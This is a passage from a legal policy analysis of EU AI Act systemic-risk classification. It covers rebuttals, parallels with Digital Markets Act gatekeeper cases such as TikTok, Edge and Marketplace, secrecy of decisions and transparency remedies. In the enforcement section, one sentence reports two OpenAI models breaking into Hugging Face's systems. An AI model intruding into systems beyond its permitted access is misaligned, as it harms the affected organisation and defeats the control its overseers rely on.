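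The date of 18 July 2026 in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) is therefore probably an error. The law firm gives 28 April 2026 in another passage, and it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion and open-source exemption as the 2025 text.

The Commission changed the guidelines substantially just before publishing them, though the text has been stable since. It raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models tenfold and replaced the test for modifying a systemic-risk model. Pinsent Masons reported that under the draft, a modifier took on the extra duties if it used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have become a systemic-risk provider. Under the final text it would not, because the threshold is now a third of the original model's compute, or about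 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in this case. The draft's figure still applies only if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute.

### How much a developer can plan around

The European Commission claims that the guidelines "provide legal certainty". That is a fair claim for the many developers who are far from any threshold and can determine their status with a simple calculation or by comparing their model with the worked examples.

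The guidelines are much less useful to developers close to a compute threshold, for whom the exceptions matter most. For example, the Commission does not explain how much a modification must change a model's capabilities or risk for the change to be "significant".

Possible revisions to the guidelines are a separate problem, and they can affect companies whose models are far below a threshold today. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model that learns from a larger one trained with 5 × 10^25. The larger model's compute does not count toward the small model's total, so the developer starts a six-month training run expecting to stay outside the systemic-risk class. Halfway through, the Commission removes that exclusion from its list, which it has warned "may change as technology evolves". The small model's total becomes 5.5 × 10^25, and the developer has two weeks to notify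 the Commission. It cannot recover the money it has already spent, and the warning makes it hard to claim a legitimate expectation that the exclusion would remain.

The Commission could reduce this risk without amending the Act by promising that a stricter counting rule will apply only to training runs that begin after it publishes the change. The guidelines currently contain no such promise.

The Commission could also borrow from competition law. According to vLex's *Commission Adopts De Minimis Notice For Minor Agreements*, the notice that followed *Expedia* commits the Commission not to investigate agreements below its market-share thresholds, and not to fine companies that believed in good faith they were below them. A similar promise to developers that estimate their compute honestly would leave the Commission free to classify an unusual model correctly. The developer would have to comply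 from then on, but the Commission would not fine it for having relied on the published threshold.

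## How the same kind of test has worked under the Digital Markets Act

The closest precedent for rebuttals under the AI Act is the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. The DMA imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach their customers. It identifies gatekeepers through presumptions that companies can rebut. The Commission has decided such rebuttals since 2023, and the EU courts have reviewed several of its decisions.

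The General Court explained the system in *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23), a case about TikTok. Under Article 3(1) of the DMA, a gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and has an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably have one soon. Article 3(2) attaches a threshold to each requirement:

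| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of EUR 75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

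### Article 3(5) and Article 52(2) compared

A company that passes the thresholds can contest its status under Article 3(5) of the DMA. Much of the wording reappears in Article 52(2) of the AI Act:

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) |
|---|---|---|
| When to argue | With the notification | With the notification |
| Strength of the case | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" | The same words |
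| How often it should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| What the company concedes | It meets the thresholds | Its model meets the condition of having high-impact capabilities |
| What it must show | It does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | Its model presents no systemic risks |
| Reason for the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
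| "Manifestly" | In the article itself | Only in the guidelines, for the capability argument |
| Time for a first decision | 45 working days | No limit |
| Further stage | Market investigation, with a target of five months | None |

The guidelines also share a phrase with recital 23 of the DMA, which puts the "burden of adducing evidence" on the company.

The Commission brought the AI Act closer to the DMA by allowing the capability argument despite the wording of Article 52(2). A provider making that argument, like a company contesting gatekeeper status under the DMA, accepts that the threshold is met but disputes the resulting legal presumption.

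The no-risk argument has no real counterpart in the DMA. A platform that businesses depend on is a gatekeeper even if it treats them well. Under recital 23, the Commission must disregard claims that a company's conduct makes markets more efficient. The Commission similarly refuses to count safeguards in a rebuttal under the AI Act.

The word "manifestly" also applies at a different stage under each law. Under the DMA, the Commission can reject arguments at once if they do not manifestly call the presumptions into question. If the arguments do manifestly call them into question, the Commission can open a market investigation and question competitors and customers before it decides. The AI Act has no such stage, so the guidelines apply the word to the final decision.

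This could help or hurt an AI provider. A provider whose arguments manifestly call the presumption into question might win outright, whereas the same arguments under the DMA would only have led to an investigation. But the Commission could hold that Article 52(2) still requires the provider to "demonstrate" its case, and reject arguments that would have led to an investigation under the DMA. The Commission could gather more information or test the model itself before deciding, but Article 52 does not require it to.

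Waiting for a decision is also less burdensome under the DMA, because a gatekeeper's duties begin six months after the Commission lists its service in a designation decision. A systemic-risk provider has to comply as soon as its model meets the condition.

### The first round of rebuttals

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Microsoft both notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and it issued its first decisions on 5 September. Some companies won immediately. Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, for example, met the thresholds, but the Commission left them out of its first designations. ByteDance later told the General Court that the Commission skipped the investigation only where a company had "clearly and comprehensively" shown that it did not meet the requirements.

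Other rebuttals led to an investigation, a court case or both:

| Service | Commission's decision | Outcome in the General Court |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rejected without an investigation, 5 September 2023 | Rejection upheld, 17 July 2024; appeal pending |
| Meta's Messenger | Rejected without an investigation, 5 September 2023 | Rejection upheld, 3 June 2026 |
| Meta's Marketplace | Rejected without an investigation, 5 September 2023 | Designation annulled, 3 June 2026 |
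| Apple's iMessage | Accepted after an investigation, 12 February 2024 | Apple's complaints about its classification inadmissible, 8 July 2026 |
| Microsoft's Edge | Accepted after an investigation, 12 February 2024 | Acceptance upheld against a challenge by Opera, 2 September 2026 |
| Microsoft's Bing and Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation, 12 February 2024 | Opera did not challenge this part |

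The investigations took about five months, so the Commission came close to its target.

### Why Microsoft's arguments succeeded

Microsoft won mainly by showing how small its services were next to their rivals. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026) reports that Edge, Microsoft's web browser, accounted for 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. Bing had 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. The Commission accepted that Edge had many users in absolute terms, but considered its use too low compared with other browsers for it to be an important gateway.

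Edge was a difficult case because Microsoft gives it so many advantages. It comes with Windows, sits on the taskbar and opens links by default, and Microsoft showed a message discouraging people from using it to download a rival browser. Yet it had 20% to 30% of browsing time on Windows computers, while Chrome had 50% to 60%. The General Court held that how much a service benefits from such advantages matters more than their existence. An AI provider could similarly argue that a large training run is only an advantage, and that the model's test results show it gained little from it.

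The Commission also considered who controls Edge. The browser depends on Blink, the software that turns a website's code into a visible page, and the separate Chromium project manages Blink. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release of 2 September, confirms that the Commission could take this into account. I doubt an equivalent argument would work for an AI model, because its capabilities are the same whoever controls its components.

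The investigation produced evidence that Microsoft would have struggled to collect on its own. The Commission sent questions to competitors, website owners and developers, and fewer than a third of the business users and other participants called Edge important or crucial. According to PPC Land, the court found that the right to good administration requires the Commission to investigate diligently and consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained. An AI provider could cite the ruling if the Commission had test results for rival models and decided the case without looking at them, though the court was discussing market investigations.

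### Why TikTok's arguments failed

ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was below the threshold and that its market value came mostly from China. It also argued that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, had no "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's, and earned little from advertising. It said its position was not entrenched, since Meta and Google had successfully copied its short videos.

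The Commission rejected all of this, and the General Court agreed with the result. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the threshold. It was growing quickly and had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years. ByteDance pointed to the decision on Microsoft's services, but Edge was a tenth the size of Chrome, and the court saw no comparable gap for TikTok. It added that the Commission must assess each case individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions on other companies.

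ByteDance also argued that businesses could reach TikTok's users elsewhere, showing that about 82% of them also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook. This argument failed because, in ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of the users of every network also used two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network would be a gateway. An AI provider that argued that its model makes factual errors, or that customers can easily switch to another one, would probably fail for the same reason, because this is true of the leading models as well.

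### The standard of proof and the evidence

The General Court rejected ByteDance's argument that doubts about its gatekeeper status, or prima facie evidence against it, should be enough to trigger an investigation. The court inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. It also held that the Commission cannot demand evidence that conclusively rebuts a presumption.

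This leaves a wide range between a mere doubt and conclusive proof, and little other case law narrows it. In *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Schrepel (2026) searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in this one.

The court was more generous about the type of evidence. A company can use any argument, quantitative or not, that relates directly to one of the presumptions. The list of relevant factors in recital 23 is not exhaustive, and the recital expressly excludes only economic justifications, such as attempts to define a market or prove efficiencies.

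On this basis the court found that the Commission had made two legal errors by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover and the advertising revenue as irrelevant. Neither error led to annulment, because an error could do so only if it might have changed the outcome, and the Commission's other reasons were enough to support its decision. An AI provider that goes to court will likewise need more than a mistake in the Commission's reasoning.

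A company does not have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but it must support claims about its own business. ByteDance had asserted that it had no ecosystem without describing its services and how they were connected. By the same reasoning, an AI provider could object if the Commission expected it to supply competitors' unpublished test results, but it could not be vague about its own training methods.

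The strictest rule is that a company must submit all its arguments with its notification. It can add to them later only to answer a point in the decision on which it had no chance to comment. When ByteDance presented new figures in court comparing TikTok with a wider group of platforms, the judges refused to consider them.

This rule would be harsh for an AI provider that notified the Commission before training. If the Commission rejected its forecast and the finished model turned out as weak as predicted, the provider might be unable to show a court the test results. The provider could argue that the judges justified the rule partly by the need for quick designations, while Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Schrepel points out that companies in ordinary competition cases may present new evidence to the General Court.

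### The appeal

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU to have decision designating*. The Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026 in its Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) called it the first gatekeeper appeal to get that far.

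According to Courthouse News, ByteDance's lawyers told the judges that a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that it was supposed to act before a platform became untouchable.

ByteDance also argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, and that the General Court had merged them. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains that the opening paragraph requires a company to demonstrate that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper, which ByteDance considers the higher standard. A later paragraph sets the test for an investigation, which requires only arguments that manifestly call the presumptions into question.

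If ByteDance is right, the AI guidelines are harder to interpret. Article 52(2) of the AI Act resembles the paragraph with the higher standard, but the Commission's test for the capability argument is worded like the easier test for opening an investigation. A provider could argue that the Commission had committed itself to the easier test, and the Commission would answer that guidelines cannot relax the law.

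On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court on the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments. As Schrepel summarises it, Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and explained that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He criticised the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" in reaching that standard.

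Biondi also took a position that would help companies. Under the DMA, the Commission "may" open an investigation when the arguments are strong enough, but in his view it must, because it cannot reject such arguments without one. If the Court agrees, an AI provider with an equally strong case would have weaker procedural protection than a DMA company, unless the Commission treated that case as sufficient to win.

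As far as public reports show, the Court had not ruled by early December 2026. By then, ByteDance had been contesting its status for more than three years. The General Court denied it interim measures in February 2024, so it had to comply in the meantime.

### Marketplace, iMessage and Opera

Meta's case over Marketplace, the section of Facebook where people sell things, shows how a company can win. On 31 July 2023, about five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited the number of listings each user could publish. It argued that the limit might have removed business users from the service. According to the law firm De Bandt, the Commission rejected this argument without an investigation and relied on data from the previous three years.

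The General Court annulled the designation on 3 June 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the press release on the case, gives two reasons. First, the Commission could not rely on past data alone, because the legality of a decision depends on the facts and law when the Commission adopts it. Second, the Commission had not analysed what the changes meant for Marketplace, so Meta could not understand the decision and the judges could not review it.

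The ruling could matter for AI models because the Commission compares them with the leading ones at the time of notification. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments ten months later, when the leading models have become much more capable, the provider could argue that the Commission used an outdated comparison, as it did with Marketplace. The Commission would have to show that the AI Act fixes the comparison at the date of notification, which Article 52 does not do expressly.

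Meta was less successful with Messenger. The court held that Messenger was a separate service from Facebook despite the links between them, and that people who used both still counted as Messenger users. Meta's arguments were too weak to require an investigation.

Apple persuaded the Commission not to designate iMessage but objected to the classification of iMessage as a messaging service covered by the DMA. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026), the General Court found the complaint inadmissible because the classification alone imposed no duties. A provider that wins a rebuttal under the AI Act probably could not challenge an unfavourable passage in the decision either. It might be able to challenge a finding that its model is general-purpose, because that status carries its own duties.

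Opera's case shows that a competitor can sometimes challenge the Commission's decision to accept a rebuttal. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show Edge users a list of alternative browsers, which would probably have included Opera. The General Court therefore accepted that the decision concerned Opera directly and individually, although Opera lost on the substance. AI developers will find it harder to show direct and individual concern, because the duties of a systemic-risk provider protect the public, and a competitor benefits only indirectly when another company has to bear the cost of complying.

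### A threshold without a rebuttal

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and the content they carry, does not allow a comparable rebuttal. The Commission designates platforms and search engines as "very large" once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, the law's figure for 10% of the population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can dispute the count, but it cannot avoid designation by arguing that its service poses no systemic risk. Zalando (T-348/23) and Amazon (T-367/23) challenged their designations and lost in the General Court in 2025.

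In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list under the Digital Services Act as a search engine. OpenAI can argue that a model behind ChatGPT poses no systemic risk under the AI Act, but that argument would not remove ChatGPT from the list.

### From user numbers to capabilities

Microsoft based its case on facts that already existed. Outside companies measure how much people use each browser, and the Commission could check one source against another. Companies notifying under the DMA usually already have at least three years of figures. An AI provider may have only a forecast, but would still have to make its case with a high degree of plausibility if the courts apply the same standard.

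User numbers are also easier to compare than capabilities. A company can tell from the DMA cases that being ten times smaller than the leader may be enough and that being half its size probably is not. The Commission has given no such ratio for AI models. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a model trained with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute would be roughly eight months behind, and one trained with half the compute would be less than three months behind. A provider cannot tell whether either gap is large enough.

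A platform can also lose its designation if its user numbers fall below the threshold. The Commission dropped Marketplace's designation for this reason in 2025, as RTÉ reported, so Meta's victory a year later had little practical effect. An AI model's compute total, by contrast, stays above the threshold even if almost nobody uses the model any more.

The Commission could still borrow some of the DMA's procedure without changing the AI Act. It could use its guidelines to set itself a target of 45 working days for a first answer and five months for difficult cases, and to promise not to reject a plausible forecast before asking for more evidence or testing the model.

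## What outsiders can see of classification decisions

Cases under the Digital Markets Act are easy to compare because the Commission publishes its decisions with the confidential parts removed. ByteDance, for example, could cite the decision on Microsoft's services in its own court case. AI providers have no such decisions to cite. As of early December 2026, no rebuttal under the AI Act was publicly known, and outsiders could not tell whether any company had tried one. Without that information, it is hard to assess the charge that the Commission and the companies settle in private which models the Act covers.

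### The list and its gaps

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date. In doing so, the Commission must protect intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the article sets no deadline for the first list. No official list had been found by early December 2026.

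| Information | Does the Act or the Commission make it public? |
|---|---|
| The thresholds and the guidelines | Yes |
| The names of systemic-risk models | Article 52(6) requires it, subject to trade secrets |
| Notifications and compute estimates | No, providers file them confidentially |
| Arguments against classification | No, providers file them confidentially |
| Decisions to accept or reject those arguments | Article 52 states no duty to publish them |
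| Designation decisions | Article 52 requires only that the model appear on the list |
| Informal contact with the AI Office | No |

Even a complete list would not show which providers had won a rebuttal, because their models would be missing from it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If the Commission listed 60, the other 17 might include models whose providers had won a rebuttal, but also models that nobody offers in the EU, models that providers had failed to report, and models that outsiders had wrongly placed above the threshold. Outsiders would see a sign of a successful rebuttal only if the Commission had listed the model and then removed it.

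The exception for trade secrets is easiest to justify before a model's release. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, and competitors could learn from a public entry at that point that a large training run was coming. After release, they would learn little from the list except that training the model probably took over 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI and others already try to estimate training compute. The Commission could name the model without publishing the provider's own figure.

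### Confidential files and informal contact

Providers send the European Commission their notifications and requests for reassessment through the EU SEND platform. The Commission also uses it to receive serious incident reports, Code of Practice signatories' safety frameworks and model reports, and other companies' reports on how they comply. Outsiders therefore cannot check a classification against the provider's own account of its model's risks unless the provider publishes that account.

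In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to keep such information confidential to protect public safety and security as well as trade secrets. It has good reason to, since a provider making the no-risk argument might have to describe which dangerous tasks its model can almost perform, and one making the capability argument might submit the scaling curves it uses to plan its next model.

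Much of the contact between providers and the AI Office takes place outside any formal procedure. The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" while a model is still in training, especially from providers of systemic-risk models, and invites companies that expect difficulties to contact it. For companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission promises to give "particular consideration to their challenging situation", especially so that they can release their models on time.

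That promise is about compliance, not classification, and it appears in a passage on the period just after the duties began. The Commission does not explain what the consideration involves or when it ends. A newcomer might get several extra months to set up its security, and an established competitor would have no way of knowing.

The Code of Practice also affects how closely the AI Office looks at a company. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and it expects to trust them more. Companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and model access. The AI Office may therefore examine two similar models to different depths. This is not favouritism, because any provider can sign and the Commission announced the difference in advance.

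Informal contact with the AI Office is useful while the rules are new and partly unclear, but it can also settle a classification without a formal decision. Suppose a company asks about a small model that it distilled from its larger systemic-risk model, where the small model's own training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' lifecycle and counting rules conflict on such models. If a staff member replies that the small model counts as a separate model, the company doesn't notify the Commission, which then has nothing to decide. A competitor with the same kind of model might read the guidelines more cautiously, notify, and take on the extra duties.

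### Enforcement since August 2025

The first notifications should have reached the Commission by mid-August 2025, because the guidelines gave companies two weeks from 2 August to report any systemic-risk model they had trained, were training or planned to train for release after that date. The Commission has been able to designate models and to accept or reject companies' arguments against classification since 2 August 2025, a year before it gained the power to fine. In the 16 months that followed, it published no count of notifications and, as far as public records show, no designation or decision on a company's arguments.

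For most of that time, supervision was "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. It became more formal on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must have had some working list of them, though no public list had appeared.

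Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received one, but did not name them. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) similarly reports that dozens of companies received requests.

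Virkkunen explained that some providers had not received the request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. The Commission may already have known what it would have asked them. Unlike an informal question, however, a formal request has legal force, and if a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies in close dialogue gave answers as complete as those the Commission demanded from the others.

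The Commission has also declined to confirm more basic facts. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson insisted at a press briefing on 11 September 2026 that the Commission was fully enforcing the Act and could even recall models. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU. Without that information, an outsider may not know whether a given model needs to be classified at all.

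Members of the European Parliament have complained that they learn too little, too late. After two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv had earlier reported in a headline that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the blog post, but the public cannot check because incident reports are confidential too.

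The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's forecast is about right, that is one person for every two models above the systemic-risk threshold, not counting the many smaller general-purpose models. A unit this small will depend heavily on evidence that companies prepare themselves. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

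### Why no rebuttal is known

The lack of known rebuttals does not show that the Commission is hiding any. So far, mainly providers with new models have had to notify the Commission, and the leading companies among them would have a weak case for rebuttal. Some providers may also prefer to comply because many of their customers and investors expect the same safety work.

Providers of outdated models have much better arguments, but many don't need to notify the Commission yet. If their models were on the market before 2 August 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Suppose the provider of a model as capable as GPT-4, which scored 1.60 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, waits until then to notify the Commission. If progress continues at the usual pace, the leading models would score about 3.75 by that time, so the older model would be almost four years of progress behind.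 Waiting until the deadline strengthens the provider's case because the Commission compares models at the time of notification.

The first large group of strong rebuttals may therefore arrive in the summer of 2027. Epoch AI had found about 30 models above the threshold by April 2025. If providers still offer half of these models in the EU and contest their status, the Commission will have to decide about 15 similar cases at once, with no published decision as a guide.

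Two other explanations are less reassuring. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, so companies may have filed arguments that are still pending. The Commission may instead have accepted or rejected some without announcing it.

### How secrecy could lead to negotiated coverage

Suppose two companies each file a forecast that puts their model 0.6 points behind the leader, and the Commission accepts one and rejects the other. Each company receives reasons only for its own case. The rejected company could argue that the Commission had treated like cases differently, but only if it knew about the other case, and its right of access covers only its own file.

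Unpublished decisions also favour companies that deal with the Commission often. The guidelines do not specify how far behind the leading models a model must be to avoid classification. A large developer that has contested the status of three models will have a fair idea of the margin, and so will a law firm with several such clients. A start-up filing its first notice will lack this knowledge and may pay the same law firm for it, although the Commission could publish it for free.

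Both the company and the AI Office may benefit if the Office accepts the company's argument without publicity. The company avoids expensive duties, and the Office, which has a small staff, has one less model to supervise. The people who would bear the risk take no part in the procedure and cannot object to a decision they don't know about. There is no public evidence that such a bargain has occurred, but one could occur without breaking any publication rule.

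The evidence leaves room for judgement. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces the Act partly using criteria that providers set themselves. One of her examples is from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. That is a cautious choice when the aim is to find dangerous abilities.

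A provider contesting its status would prefer to count refusals as failures, which lowers its model's score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses the other 60. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. The provider can honestly report either figure if it explains how it counted refusals, but the choice could decide whether the model looks like one of the most advanced. If the Commission accepted 40% from one company and insisted on 70% from another, no one could notice without a published explanation.

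### How far the safeguards answer the charge

The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and the EU courts can review those decisions in public judgments, so it cannot make whatever deal it likes. One lawsuit over a rejected rebuttal would probably reveal more about the Commission's approach than anything it has published so far.

These safeguards mostly protect the provider, however. A provider whose rebuttal the Commission accepts has no reason to sue, and outsiders will usually lack standing, so the courts are much more likely to correct the Commission when it is too strict than when it is too lenient.

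The scientific panel is the best check on excessive leniency by the Commission. Its members can compare public benchmark results with the list, once there is one, and alert the Commission to a model that seems to be missing. They do not need the provider's permission. But if they do not know that the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, or why, they can only guess what it overlooked.

Other people can help to a lesser extent. 高 describes a complaint tool open to anyone, a separate channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a company had submitted misleading test results could report it even if the classification decision was not public. Most other complainants would have to rely on what they can observe of the model's behaviour.

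The Act's advisory forum, which has one co-chair for commercial members and one for non-commercial members, also receives some information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office updated the forum on its enforcement activities on 16 November 2026. Such a briefing could include the number of notifications and rebuttals without identifying any company.

A company that trains a leading model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP also has little room to negotiate, because its compute is far above the threshold and the model's test results are public. Unequal treatment is most likely for models just above 10^25 FLOP, outdated models, and models whose compute depends on an unclear counting rule. Outsiders also know least about these models, because the models attract less attention than the leading ones and it is harder to tell which side of the threshold their compute falls on.

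### What a request for documents could reach

EU citizens, EU residents and companies with a registered office in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration but cannot issue binding orders.

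The Commission may refuse access to a document to protect commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It may also refuse access to protect unfinished decision-making. When it refuses access to protect public security, it does not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission must release the rest.

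A request for a provider's training methods, compute estimate or unpublished test results would probably fail. A request for the decision itself is more likely to succeed once the model is on the market, because the Commission could black out the figures and leave the reasoning. The chances of getting notes of informal meetings, if any exist, are somewhere in between.

The biggest obstacle is that in some fields, including cartels, state aid and mergers, the EU courts let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential. In merger cases, the presumption can apply even after the case closes. The Commission would probably ask for the same treatment under the AI Act, since AI Act files also contain information that companies had to hand over.

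An applicant could cite the case of PTC Therapeutics, a drug company that tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a redacted clinical study report. The Court of Justice ruled against the company in 2020, holding that the agency did not have to presume the report confidential and that a company must explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. However, the ruling only allowed an agency to disclose a document and does not oblige the Commission to be equally open.

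The most useful request might be for a copy of every decision since 2 August 2025 to accept or reject arguments under Article 52. If there were none, the Commission would have to say so, and outsiders would know that no provider had yet won or lost such an argument. If there were some, even a refusal to release them would normally confirm that they existed. The request would not reveal an oral answer to a company that then decided not to notify.

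Outsiders have few ways to force the Commission to publish the list itself. An individual would find it very hard to sue over its absence, because the Commission must generally have failed to adopt an act addressed to that person. A member state or the European Parliament could sue for failure to act. The Commission could reply that Article 52(6) sets no deadline, but that argument weakens the longer it waits.

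### The contrast with the United States

In 2026 the United States controlled model releases case by case, without a published threshold. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

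An EU provider is in a much stronger position. It can calculate in advance whether the presumption will apply, argue against it, and receive reasons that a court can review. Classification also does not stop it from selling its model. The public does not share all of these advantages. Americans could see that Anthropic's models had disappeared, even if the government did not fully explain why. In the EU, the model would stay on sale after a successful rebuttal, and outsiders would not notice that its provider's extra duties had ended.

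### Publishing more without exposing trade secrets

The Commission could make its decisions easier to check without asking legislators to amend the Act:

| Remedy | What outsiders would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A list with the date and legal ground for each entry | Which models are in the class, and whether through compute or designation | Models still in training |
| A yearly count of notifications, rebuttals and outcomes | How often companies contest their status and win | Small numbers may identify a company |
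| Anonymous summaries of decisions | Which arguments succeed, and by what margin | Experts may guess the model |
| Redacted decisions, published after release | The reasoning in each case | Staff time and disputes over redactions |
| A deadline for decisions | Roughly when a case must have ended | Rushed decisions in difficult cases |
| Published answers to general questions | How the AI Office reads unclear rules | Answers may depend on confidential facts |

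A yearly count of rebuttals would take almost no effort to produce and would settle the most basic question, whether the rebuttal procedure is used at all. It would be little help to a provider preparing its own case, because the provider might learn, for example, that four of nine rebuttals succeeded, but not why.

Anonymous summaries would help more. The Commission could describe rebuttals without naming the models, as it does with the reference models in its guidelines. A summary might say that the provider of a text model trained with between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP forecast scores about a year behind the leaders, and that the Commission accepted the argument because tests on smaller models supported the forecast. Such a summary, with ranges instead of exact figures, would tell other providers roughly how far behind the leaders is enough.

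Redacted decisions would reveal more, because a named competitor, researcher or panel member could check the reasoning against the finished model. If the provider had forecast modest programming ability and the model turned out to be excellent at programming, somebody would probably notice. The Commission could protect plans for future models by waiting to publish until the model had been on the market for six months. A longer delay would protect companies better, but AI develops so quickly that a decision published three years later would be little use as a guide.

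A deadline for classification decisions works best alongside a duty to publish them. Outsiders would learn little if the Commission could keep its decisions secret, and without a deadline it could leave a difficult case undecided and unpublished for years. The Digital Markets Act's time targets would be a reasonable starting point, with more time for cases where a provider notifies before training and has only forecasts to offer.

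Martino Lena proposes a different kind of disclosure. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a provider must make a judgement that is not purely technical, and providers would explain their choices at each point. She designed it for safety claims in general, but it would suit rebuttals well. Every provider would have to state, for example, how it treated refusals and why it chose its benchmarks. The AI Office could then compare providers on the same points, though the taxonomy would need updating as testing methods change.

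None of this would reveal the advice that the AI Office gives before a company notifies. The American tax authority publishes its private rulings to individual taxpayers after removing their names, although other taxpayers cannot rely on them as precedents. The AI Office could similarly add a short, anonymous answer to its public FAQ whenever it settles an unclear point for one company. In the distillation example, the more cautious competitor would then learn how the AI Office reads the rule and could ask for the same treatment, and critics could object to that specific reading.
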